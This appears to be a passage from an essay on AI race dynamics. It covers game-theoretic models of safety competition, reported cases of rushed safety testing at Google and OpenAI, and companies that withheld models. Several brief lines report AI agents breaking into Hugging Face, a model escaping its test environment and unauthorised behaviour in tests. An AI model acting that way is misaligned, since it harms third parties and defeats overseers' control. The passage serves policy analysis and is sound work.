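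*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues informally that developers are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, gain little by cheating, and lose a lot if everybody cheats. In the stag hunt above, trust is A's estimate of x, and the other four conditions concern the payoffs 5, 0.5, 4.5 and 2. Companies and governments can try to change each of these. For example, if long contracts with customers raised the payoff of a company that slows down alone from 0.5 to 1.5, A would need to be only 50% sure that B would slow down, not 75%.

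### How much caution a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works safely with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

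Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by d. Armstrong and colleagues state the result for this case without the algebra, which goes as follows:

1. The leader chooses safety s. The follower starts d behind, so it can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d.
2. If the follower overtakes by the narrowest margin, its payoff is just under s − d.
3. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e).
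4. It therefore overtakes if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most d/e, where d is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or full safety if d/e is above 1. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' formula. With a lead of 0.25 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If the leader tried a safety of 0.6 when e = 1, the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.35, which it would prefer to getting nothing. Two teams with equal capabilities take no precautions, even if their enmity is slight.

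This supports the companies' complaint, especially as leads at the frontier last only weeks. But the same algebra has a consequence that the paper does not discuss. In the model, a careful developer can make the world considerably safer by giving up the lead, contrary to the companies' argument from necessity. Suppose that the leader, with d = 0.25 and e = 0.5, publicly binds itself to full safety. The follower then overtakes, but it needs to be only slightly more than 0.25 less careful than the leader, so it chooses a safety of almost 0.75. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 25%, while the leader's payoff drops from 0.5 to about 0.375. This assumes that the follower sees the commitment, believes it, and does not want to run more risk than winning requires.

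Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities vary at random between 0 and 2, so that the best team can be further ahead than any rival could make up by dropping all its precautions:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
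| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two are closer in capability. But adding teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

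Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a team that learns a rival is just behind it cuts its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in. Taken at face value, this result is an argument against the outside inspections and shared test results that many people recommend for AI companies. But the result depends on teams choosing only once, so that none can use the information to respond to a rival that speeds up.

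### When losing control is worse than losing the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a win by the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. Most of its authors work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, models two states, a front-runner and a laggard. Each decides once whether to race or to pause. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If it paused, it keeps control.

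The states' choices depend on four quantities. The capability gap is the front-runner's lead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The last quantity is uncertainty about the prize, σ. The larger it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning.

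Let q be a state's chance of losing when both states follow the same policy. Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for C, which for a 15% risk are:

- if the rival pauses, pause when C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1;
- if the rival races, pause when C ≥ (0.85 × W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

For two equally capable states, q is 0.5. Putting in the three pairs of values that the authors use for their diagrams gives:

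| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, two equal states both race if they put C below 1.6, an outcome called Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, which is the stag hunt again, and each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does, which is called Safe Harmony. The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when one state is ahead. With W and σ as in the top row and C at 2, a front-runner that would win an even contest 88% of the time pauses even though the laggard races. The front-runner's lead is long enough to survive the pause, while the laggard can win only by racing.

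So a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and a front-runner may even have reason to pause alone. But "pausing" in these formulas means building superintelligence with full precautions, so when both states pause, one of them still wins the prize, safely and without delay. A real moratorium would be less attractive, and a state that had to postpone the benefits for a decade would need a higher C to agree. As evidence that C is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and government safety institutes. These suggest growing concern, but they don't show that any government puts C above 1.6. Companies may well put C lower than states do, because a company that cares only about its shareholders would measure a catastrophe by their lost share value rather than by the harm to a whole population.

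*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. Suppose, for example, that the first company to deploy earns 5, and that a catastrophe costing each company 100 follows with a probability of 20% whoever deploys. A company expects to lose 20 whether it or its rival moves first, and moving first earns it 5. But if its own restraint lowered the probability by six percentage points, holding back would reduce its expected loss by 6 and cost it only 5 in earnings. The bleak result therefore requires both that the catastrophe hurt everyone and that one company's restraint do almost nothing to prevent it. Companies make this second claim about themselves when they argue that someone else would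 simply take the lead.

### Whether more rivals make each company hurry more

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, which makes the race faster and raises the risk of doom.

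When enough firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an invented example, a catastrophe is worth −10 to a company and a safe win is worth 4. If the company stays out, its rivals cause a catastrophe with a probability of 50%, so staying out is worth −5. Joining raises the probability to 52% but gives the company a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Joining is therefore worth −5.2 + 0.48 = −4.72, which is better than −5. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." A chief executive can thus be sincere in fearing AGI and asking for regulation, and still spend billions on building it.

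Two further results complicate the policy advice. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. When there are few, each may spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk. Firms find restraint hard in this model, but if one can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down as well, according to the University of Chicago's account.

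Economists have long argued about whether more competition makes each competitor try harder. In two classic models, several firms race for one patent, and a firm that spends more is more likely to succeed in any given month. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), firms pay for their research in advance, and each firm spends less when a new rival enters. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), firms pay as they go until one of them wins, and each firm spends more when a new rival enters.

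A simple version shows how large the difference can be. In it, quadrupling a firm's spending doubles its chance of success per month, there is no interest, and the patent is worth V. When n firms pay in advance, each spends V(n − 1)/(2n²), which is V/8 with two firms and V/9 with three, a fall of 11%. When they pay as they go, each firm's rate of success is V(n − 1)/(2n − 1), which rises from V/3 to 2V/5 when the third firm enters, so each firm spends 44% more per month. A new rival lowers every firm's chance of winning, so money paid in advance brings a smaller return. But if firms pay as they go, the new rival also shortens the time they have to keep paying, so a high rate of spending costs less in total. In both cases the invention arrives sooner because more firms are trying.

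AI companies do both, committing to chips and data centres years ahead and paying for salaries and electricity as they go. The patent models therefore don't clearly predict how a new competitor would affect each existing company's effort, although they all predict that the field as a whole would move faster. They also leave out the possibility of disaster, so they cover only the speed of the race.

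In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race in which each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. With two developers, each spends 11%; with three, 50%; and with four, 95%, the highest share the model allows. This steady rise depends on his assumption that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are. If every new developer brings its own danger, each may slow down when another enters, though the total risk still grows in his calculated examples.

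### What one company's delay costs, and what it achieves

Gan also tries to separate the race for the prize from another reason for haste, which Bengio described in 2023 as an externality. With three developers, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates and ignores the rest, which falls on its rivals. The model's main scenario covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate AI engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three and served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

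Slowing down helps in this model because safety research gets more time. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated risk by at least a certain amount:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly interest rate, κ is how strongly the contest rewards early arrival, and π is the prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain. With Gan's numbers this comes to 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month. For the three developers acting together it is only r, or 0.25%. Most of the difference comes from the prize term. The two reasons for haste multiply each other, so the share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on the order in which he removes them. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%. If the chance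 of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%.

The model also gives an estimate of how much a developer's chance of winning the prize falls if it slows down alone. Three equal developers each have a 33% chance. By Gan's formula, arriving six weeks late, the length of the delay that Anthropic announced, reduces a developer's chance only slightly, to 31%. Arriving a year late cuts it by about half, to 17%.

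Gan models what happens when one of three developers alone cuts its research to the level that the common rule would set. The other two also cut their research, from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. So in this model, a company that slows down alone lowers the danger and its rivals do not simply take its place, but most of the benefit requires a rule that binds all three.

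All of these figures depend on a scenario that few would accept in every detail. The 75% comes from a judgement by another group, the AI Futures Project. The common rule allows only 0.06% of computing power for capabilities research, a near-halt for almost six years. The share is this low partly because the developers' payoffs exclude revenue from customers.

The developers in Gan's model choose a pace once and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment, and each can watch the other. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β as its rival's grows. The authors summarise the danger of racing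 in a single rate, the effective hazard, and find three cases:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race;
- between that value and (1 − g)α, a race and a shared slowdown are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, the shared slowdown is an equilibrium, and racing at all times is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. For a hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leading firm gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival races regardless, and 0.3448 if it races too. Racing is therefore the firm's best reply, but slowing down would reduce its payoff by only 1.5%. A model can have a race as its equilibrium without showing that a slower company would fail.

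In the middle case, fear of a future race can keep both firms slow, since each knows that the other will speed up if it does. This works only if each firm would notice in time that the other had sped up. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, keeping to the shared pace is worth 0.4 to each firm. Speeding up is worth about 0.34 if the rival notices at once and about 0.42 if it never does. Hidden progress can therefore end a slowdown that both firms want. This matters for companies that use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access like an employee's, track that work.

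Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the opposite, that information makes a race more dangerous. The results conflict because teams in their model choose only once, so they can use what they learn only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Firms in the later model choose repeatedly, so they can also use it to respond to a rival that abandons a shared slowdown, and a rival that expects a response has less reason to abandon it. Since AI companies revise their plans all the time, the later model is the better guide for them, at least while the danger is great enough for a shared slowdown to be an equilibrium.

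### Which assumptions fit AI companies

Whether a model predicts a race depends heavily on whether it assumes a single prize. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the first AI decides the whole contest. The market for AI has not worked like that so far, since companies that had fallen behind on Epoch AI's index kept overtaking the leader. A contest with many small prizes gives each company less reason to hurry. A single prize would be the better assumption if AI's growing role in building AI made one company's lead permanent. A company that wrongly expects this may race anyway.

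The assumption that a disaster would hit every company fits the catastrophe that the chief executives describe, in which humans lose control of AI, but it fits smaller accidents badly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI faced investigations and Hugging Face suffered the damage, while their competitors carried on. Such accidents give a company its own reason to be careful, which these models mostly leave out. The models also mostly omit the harm that a catastrophe would do to the public. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that a slowdown would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about anyone else's losses. If the chief executives care about the public as much as they say, they should find it easier to slow down than the models predict.

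Companies also compete repeatedly, since they release several models a year and each can see what the others sell. In a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma at the beginning of this section, both companies slow down until one cheats, and then both go fast ever after. A company that cheats gains 3.1 in one round and loses 1 in every later round. It therefore keeps to the slowdown if it values the next round at 76% or more of the present one, and the threat of a disaster that ends the game gives it more reason to do so. So the companies might sustain a slowdown without an outside enforcer. Secret progress inside the companies could undermine it. So could a belief that the race will end soon, because a company that expects the decisive system next year has few later rounds to lose.

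A model shows what follows from assumed payoffs, but it can't show whether real companies face those payoffs. This is obvious in the two tables at the beginning, where the numbers are invented, but it is just as true of the elaborate models. Gan assumed that three developers spend half of their computing power on research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. Only the behaviour of a real company's customers, investors and competitors can show how much it loses by waiting and how its rivals respond.

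## When have rivals' moves changed the date of a release?

When a company brings a launch forward because of a rival, it provides a kind of evidence that no model with assumed payoffs can. Ideally, the public record would show the original date, the rival's move, the new date, who changed it and what testing the company dropped. None of the best-known cases has all five. Some lack the original date, though the rival's influence is fairly clear. In others, insiders agree that testing was hurried but do not agree that a rival was the reason.

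### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google reportedly responded with a "code red", an internal alarm that moves staff onto one urgent problem, because the chatbot threatened its search engine. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the test launch of a rival chatbot, Bard (Fortune, 2023). Search Engine Land notes that this was one day before Microsoft planned to present a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT built in.

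Google also changed how it reviewed new products, proposing a "green lane" that would shorten the assessment of potential harms, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The article, which draws on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, also says that Meta staff shared memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. In March 2023, Google's leaders reportedly overruled a risk assessment to release Bard to the public that month, according to Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*. Employees had already warned against the launch in internal messages that thousands of colleagues saw.

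These accounts come from journalists who spoke to insiders or saw internal material, not from documents Google published. But they agree that ChatGPT was the trigger, and they describe a change to the safety review, which is stronger evidence of competitive pressure than a launch that merely followed a rival's. Without an original release date for Bard, nobody can say how many days earlier it launched because of ChatGPT.

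Google could have kept Bard in limited testing for longer. Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had built before ChatGPT came out. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 model had alarmed OpenAI, so falling behind in 2022 had not kept Google from competing at the frontier. But because Google hurried, its recovery doesn't show how much a slower response would have hurt it.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

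The best-documented case of shortened testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework for safety. According to a Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date and testers compressed the evaluations into one week. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through them. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

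OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners". A member of the preparedness team said that a week had been enough but conceded that the timing was "squeezed". His team had rehearsed the tests for weeks and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, so the work took more than a week in total. Rehearsal helps a team run tests quickly, but it doesn't help much with interpreting an unexpected result. The team also had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time for its analysis. The team member recalled, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

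The Post's article doesn't attribute the date to a rival, but families suing OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT do. The parents of Adam Raine allege that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to Tech Policy Press. Complaints from November 2025 allege that Altman learned Google would unveil its Gemini model on 14 May and ordered OpenAI to launch a day earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

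If this is true, the case has a trigger, a decision and a decision-maker. But these are allegations by one side in a lawsuit, and they overlap with the newspaper report. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, quotes the remark about the launch party that the Post had printed two years before, so the quotation isn't independent evidence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds harsh judgements of Altman's honesty by two former OpenAI leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. Those judgements bear on how far to trust Altman's account of his motives, but not on why OpenAI chose 13 May.

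William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, before GPT-4o came out, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. His testimony suggests that GPT-4o's hurried tests were not an isolated case. But he blames the dates, and a company can set a tight date without pressure from a rival, to keep a promise to customers or to make its staff finish.

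Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, produced another claim about a skipped safety check. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Molo asked an expert witness to assume this was true, rather than to confirm it from knowledge. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), in a dispute mainly about whether he and others had betrayed OpenAI's non-profit mission. Even if Molo was right, a skipped review would not by itself show that a competitor influenced the release.

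OpenAI had ways to meet its May date without releasing everything at once. In April, its leaders had agreed with the preparedness team that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The company also held back the model's new voice feature until the autumn for further safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. So even if Google's event set the date of the announcement, OpenAI could still choose what to release that day. If OpenAI had launched a week later, it would have lost the chance to upstage Google, but it is hard to see how it would have lost its place at the frontier.

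OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which describes the company's safety evaluations and safeguards for the model, is dated 8 August, 87 days after the launch. Until then, people who used the model could not read this account of how OpenAI had tested it. The delay does not prove that the testing was late, because OpenAI could have finished the tests in May and written them up over the summer.

### From months to days

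In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers got less than a week, whereas OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to the same article. Five days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. At the time, the company was under pressure from DeepSeek, whose R1 model imitated the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's models and was free to download, Fortune (2025) reported.

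Eight sources make it likely that the testing periods shrank, but they are much weaker evidence of the cause. They attribute the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI in general, not to any one rival's launch, and nobody claims that OpenAI moved a particular date. OpenAI also had two years after GPT-4 to improve its methods, so some of the difference between six months and a few days may come from experience.

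When the news site Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. A framework can set out which tests a company must run and still leave testers too little time to run them well. A better reply is that automated tests are faster without being weaker. That is plausible for existing tests, since a computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, but less plausible for new dangers. Outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run failed tests, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The paper also cites the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, under which at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A working week is a quarter of that, though the paper applies the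 figure to outside evaluators, who start with less knowledge of the model than a company's own staff.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, would make such disputes easier to settle by having developers state roughly how many days their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment. Researchers could then check whether that number falls soon after a competitor launches something. At present even insiders may lack this information. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell whether the company had kept its promises. This is a reason to be cautious about staff testimony, whether alarming or reassuring.

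### GPT-5.2 and the December "code red"

The strongest evidence of a moved date concerns GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff, writing that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025, citing The Information). A few days later, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the launch of GPT-5.2 from later in December to 9 December because of pressure from competitors (reposted by Awesome Capital, 2025). OpenAI released the model on 11 December. Because the original date was also in December, OpenAI gained at most 20 days, well under the seven weeks that a company typically keeps first place on Epoch AI's index.

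OpenAI disputes this. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer and business products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and the company said selected customers had tested it for several weeks. If so, GPT-5.2 existed before Altman's memo, and the memo did not cause OpenAI to build it. But The Verge had claimed only that the launch date moved, and it is easier to bring a launch forward when the model is already finished. Outsiders can't tell which account of the date is right without OpenAI's launch calendar.

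The reports are also not all independent, because Sun (2025) took the dates from The Verge. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that OpenAI was racing to answer Gemini 3, according to Keegan in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. The claim that OpenAI overruled employees who wanted more time comes from a commentary by Garner (2025), *When Speed Beats Perfection*, which says they "reportedly" pushed back and identifies none of them. Those employees may have wanted the time to improve the product rather than to run more safety tests. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

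A code red is a weaker sign of emergency than the name suggests. OpenAI had declared several before, and in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), its chief research officer, Mark Chen, described them as a way to focus staff on one topic. As part of this one, Altman postponed the company's advertising plans and, according to the Journal's report, told teams to pause work on the video app Sora 2 and on the pursuit of AGI. Pressure from Google seems to have sped up a release while slowing longer-term research, at least for a few weeks.

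OpenAI would have released the model in December anyway, so it was choosing between the 11th and a date later that month. Keegan suggests that Altman feared a fall in ChatGPT's popularity because OpenAI needed cash for some $1.4 trillion of deals. That would explain his alarm about Gemini 3, but it doesn't show that launching a few days later would have done lasting damage.

### Launches that coincide

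S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) says Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of new models, first Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2. Developers take months to build such models, so Google's launch can hardly explain why Anthropic had one ready within days. At most, it explains why Anthropic released the model that week, though the order of the launches alone doesn't establish this.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OODA Loop describes OpenAI's announcement as "timed to land at the exact same moment" as Anthropic's. Even if OpenAI did choose the moment to spoil Anthropic's launch, it needed a finished model ready to release, so the timing is good evidence of rivalry but poor evidence that either company cut testing short. Both companies were also due to advertise three days later during the Super Bowl, the most-watched event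 on American television, which gave each a reason to launch that week whatever the other did.

Chance produces more coincidences than one might expect. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), a paper on research methods, reports that from a random day between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026, the average wait for the next model in its set was 14.5 days. If models appeared at random, that would mean about 20 releases in those 293 days, of which about 209 were weekdays. Assume that companies launch only on weekdays and ignore one another completely:

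- The chance that a particular release shares its day with at least one of the other 19 is 1 − (208/209)¹⁹, or about 9%.
- The chance that at least two of the 20 share a day somewhere in the period is 1 − (208/209 × 207/209 × … × 190/209), or about 61%.

We should expect some launches to coincide by chance over ten months, though it would be mildly surprising if two launches named in advance did. The calculation is rough because the set leaves out many models, and adding them would make coincidences even more common.

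Releases can also cluster because companies follow the same calendar. The longest gap between releases in that paper fell over the winter break, and when nobody launches in one period, launches bunch up in others. Conferences attract several announcements in the same week. Several companies may get a new generation of chips at about the same time, and so start and finish training at about the same time. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links a burst of launches in February 2026 to the Lunar New Year, when Chinese companies compete for a very large online audience. That fits Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released on 16 February. It doesn't explain the American models that the paper includes in the same burst, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had come out eleven days earlier.

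Governments can also cause releases to coincide. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same Thursday in July 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* said the main question about any new model at the time was whether the Trump administration would let people use it. If two companies are waiting for permission from the same government, their models may come out together even if neither is reacting to the other.

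Statistical research has not yet separated these explanations for frontier developers. The closest study, *Racing to Release* (2026), covers derivative models, which developers make by adapting somebody else's open model and share on Hugging Face. It compares how much recognition derivative models released within a 365-day window gained, controlling for the original model's release month and popularity. Early entrants gained more. Models with more competitors around them gained less in 10 of 12 months, and the effect was statistically significant in seven. *Racing to Release* links the reward for being early to a possible race to the bottom. But the reward only gives developers a motive to hurry, and doesn't show that they did. Adapting an open model also costs a tiny fraction of what a frontier model does, so a hobbyist's incentives may be a poor guide to OpenAI's.

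*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) covers frontier AI, using Epoch AI's data on eight developers and 24 benchmarks to measure how many months pass between improvements in each company's best score. A test of competitive pressure would also have to show that these intervals change when a rival launches a model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) contains a calendar of 29 frontier releases, with a source for each date, which was compiled to study share prices but could supply the release dates for such a test.

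GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the most useful design because it compares release dates for the same model in different places. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the European Union and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States. Anthropic made European users of its web app wait 71 days for Claude 3 Opus, then the best model in the world, though software developers in Europe could use it immediately. A model already on sale in America is finished, so the extra wait must have other causes, such as local law or the company's priorities. The Claude case also shows that a leading company will sometimes go ten weeks without serving some customers in a large market.

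The same idea could work for rivals. A researcher would estimate the chance of a release for each company on each working day, based on the time since its last model, the season and the dates of conferences, and then check whether that chance rises when a competitor launches. The method would miss a company that moves first because it has heard of a rival's plans, which is what the families accuse OpenAI of doing in May 2024. Detecting such a move requires the original launch date from the company's own records. The lawsuits over GPT-4o could reveal that date if they get far enough that OpenAI has to hand over its planning documents.

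## What happened when companies held back?

Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each withheld a model, or stopped part of the work on one, citing safety. Bengio's claim that "They can" depends on cases like these, because a company that held back without losing its place was evidently able to do so. How much a case proves depends on what the company kept doing in the meantime and what it lost.

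| When | What stopped | What continued | How long | Stated reason | Observed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI: release of the full GPT-2 | Research; release of smaller versions | Nine months | Misuse, such as fake news | None known |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic: release of the first Claude | Safety research with the model | Until March 2023 | Not speeding up the field | ChatGPT reached the public first |
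| February 2025 | Anthropic: release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Testing | Almost a week | Possible help with biological weapons | None visible in revenue |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | Access for selected users | Four months | Misuse in cyberattacks | Part of a lead of several months, says Amodei |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning; its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Security and alignment | None published |
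| August 2026 | Anthropic: riskier training environments; outside cyber tests | Other training | Several weeks | Security and alignment | None published |
| By mid-September 2026 | Meta: release of a Muse model | Other models | Not known | Safety and security | None known |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI: training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Sales of released models | 11 days | A model's escape from its test environment | "Real", says OpenAI, without a figure |
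| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | None published |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | Smaller-scale research; sales | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | Not yet measurable |

### Withheld models before 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator. The company said in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that it would not yet release the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news or spam in bulk. It published increasingly large versions over the following months and the full model in November. OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, since it had no product to sell at the time, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July, before the full model was released. In August, two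 researchers at Brown University published a copy of similar size. OpenAI's restraint therefore kept such a model from the public for about six months, rather than the nine that OpenAI took to release its own. This is a small piece of evidence for the companies' argument that if one of them holds back a model, somebody else will release a similar one.

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. ChatGPT came out that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. Nobody can know whether an early Claude would have won ChatGPT's audience, but if it would have, this delay did more commercial damage than any other in the table. In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion,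 according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. So a developer withheld its best model for most of a year and was still at the frontier later. But in 2022 the market barely existed and Anthropic had hardly any customers to lose, whereas a company with billions in revenue has many.

Anthropic was under more commercial pressure in February 2025, when its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that Amodei was about to close an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and that competitors were rushing to release their own models. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than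 it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

Amodei described the decision as painful. Yet Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. A one-week delay is too short to show up in figures that grow so quickly. The case is more informative about how the pressure feels from inside, since a chief executive who finds a week's delay painful will need a strong reason to wait a year.

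### Four months of Claude Mythos

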